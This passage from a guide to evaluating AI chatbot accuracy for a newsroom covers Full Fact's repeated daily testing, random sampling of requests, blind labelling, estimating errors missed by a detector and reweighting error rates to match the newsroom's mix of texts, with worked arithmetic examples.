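Full Fact's later project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, measured how answers change over time, which one-off tests miss. Staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The answers were often reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation on the most sensitive topics. But the models sometimes gave old figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

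TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, has some examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days, which is correct for the women's team, and 2022 on others. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini worked out how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August:

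14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

Standard question sets are poor predictors of errors about facts that change over time. A model could do very well on SimpleQA, which has no time-sensitive questions, and still name the wrong prime minister. A team whose users ask about current rules or office-holders needs to put dates on its test questions and update the reference answers.

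Repeating the same questions daily is good for measuring consistency, but it adds little information about other questions. One model answering 22 questions for 70 days produces 1,540 answers. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the correction for repeated measurements from the section on scoring divides this number by 1 + 69 × 0.5 = 35.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 43 independent answers. Asking 500 different questions once would be a far better way to estimate how often a model is wrong on British public affairs in general.

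### Checking the team's own texts

No public audit covers the newsroom's requests, so the editors have to sample them. If reporters have made 1,000 requests over the past three months, the editors should draw perhaps 200 at random from the whole log. Sampling from the requests that led to complaints would repeat the problem with the 39 errors, because complaints cover only the mistakes somebody noticed. Drawing from all three months also keeps one big story from dominating the sample.

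If the newsroom is comparing two models, both should answer the same 200 prompts, with the settings and tools reporters will have. Someone who isn't labelling the outputs should then remove the models' names, make the formatting uniform and shuffle the outputs, because editors may read an answer more charitably if they know it came from the expensive model.

The editors should use the same guideline as for the original dataset. It helps to mix in 30 old examples without telling the editors which they are. If the old labels mark errors in 6 of those 30 and the editors now find errors in 12, their standards have changed, and a higher error rate on the new texts may be due more to that change than to the model.

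A detector can reduce the work if the editors also check some texts it didn't flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 summaries, and the editors find errors in 40 of them. They then check 100 of the 900 unflagged summaries at random and find errors in 3. Each of these stands for 9 summaries, so the estimated total is

40 + 3 × 9 = 67

or 6.7% of all summaries. Counting only the discovered cases among the flagged texts would have given 4%. The estimate is rough, because 3 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% among the unflagged texts. The total could therefore be as low as 45 or as high as 117.

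Next, the editors compare the sample with the dataset on output length, topic, the kind and length of source, and the types of error found. Source length is especially important because every detector tested on TRIVIA+ did worst on the longest sources. If the sample and the dataset differ, the dataset's overall error rate is wrong for the newsroom even if every label is right.

### Reweighting the results

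If the dataset contains the newsroom's kinds of writing in the wrong proportions, the editors can correct the average:

error rate in use = sum over all groups of (the group's share in use × the group's error rate)

Suppose model A has errors in 5% of short texts and 30% of long ones. The dataset is 80% short texts, and the newsroom's requests are 70% long:

- On the dataset's mix, the rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%.
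- On the newsroom's mix, it is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 30% = 22.5%.

The model is equally accurate on each kind of text in the dataset and in the newsroom, but the newsroom will see more than twice as many texts with errors as the dataset average suggests.

The ranking of models can change too. If model B has errors in 8% of short texts and 20% of long ones, its overall error rate is 10.4% on the dataset's mix of lengths and 16.4% on the newsroom's. Model A does slightly better than B on the dataset but clearly worse in the newsroom. B becomes the better choice once long texts make up more than 23% of the work.

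Reweighting makes the result less certain when the heavily weighted group is small. With 80 short and 20 long texts, model A's rate of 10% on the dataset's mix has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The reweighted rate of 22.5% has a margin of about 14 points, because it depends mostly on the 20 long texts. If the editors had labelled 30 short and 70 long texts, the margin would have been about 8 points. They should look at the mix of requests before labelling, and label mostly the types of text that are common in use and often wrong.

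The method also assumes that the error rate within each group is the same in the dataset and in the newsroom's texts. If the dataset's long texts summarize news features and the newsroom's summarize audit reports with tables, 30% may be far too low. The editors can check this with their sample of real requests. If they find errors in 60% of the long texts in that sample, length was not the only relevant difference, and they should trust their own sample over the reweighted figure.

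Splitting the data by every difference at once leaves too few examples in each group. Two lengths, five topics and three kinds of source make 30 groups, so 300 labelled texts would give an average of 10 per group. The editors should divide the data by only one or two features that strongly affect the error rate.

Error type can be used to correct a detector's recall, but it can't serve as a grouping here, because nobody knows a text's errors before labelling it. On *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2-chat caught 83% of wrong numbers and 36% of errors in the order of events. If these were the only two types and equally common, its recall would be about 60%. A newsroom in which nine errors out of ten are wrong numbers and the rest are errors in the order of events could expect 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 36% = 78%, provided that numbers in reports are as easy to check as numbers in novels.

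Reweighting cannot correct for a type of writing the dataset lacks, because there is no error rate to weight. Suppose 10% of the newsroom's requests are for timelines compiled from several reports, and the dataset contains none. If 22.5% of the other texts contain errors, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if no timelines contain errors, to about 30%, if they all do. To narrow this range, the editors have to collect and label some timelines. If 12 out of 30 contain errors, the estimate for all requests becomes 0.9 × 22.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 24%.
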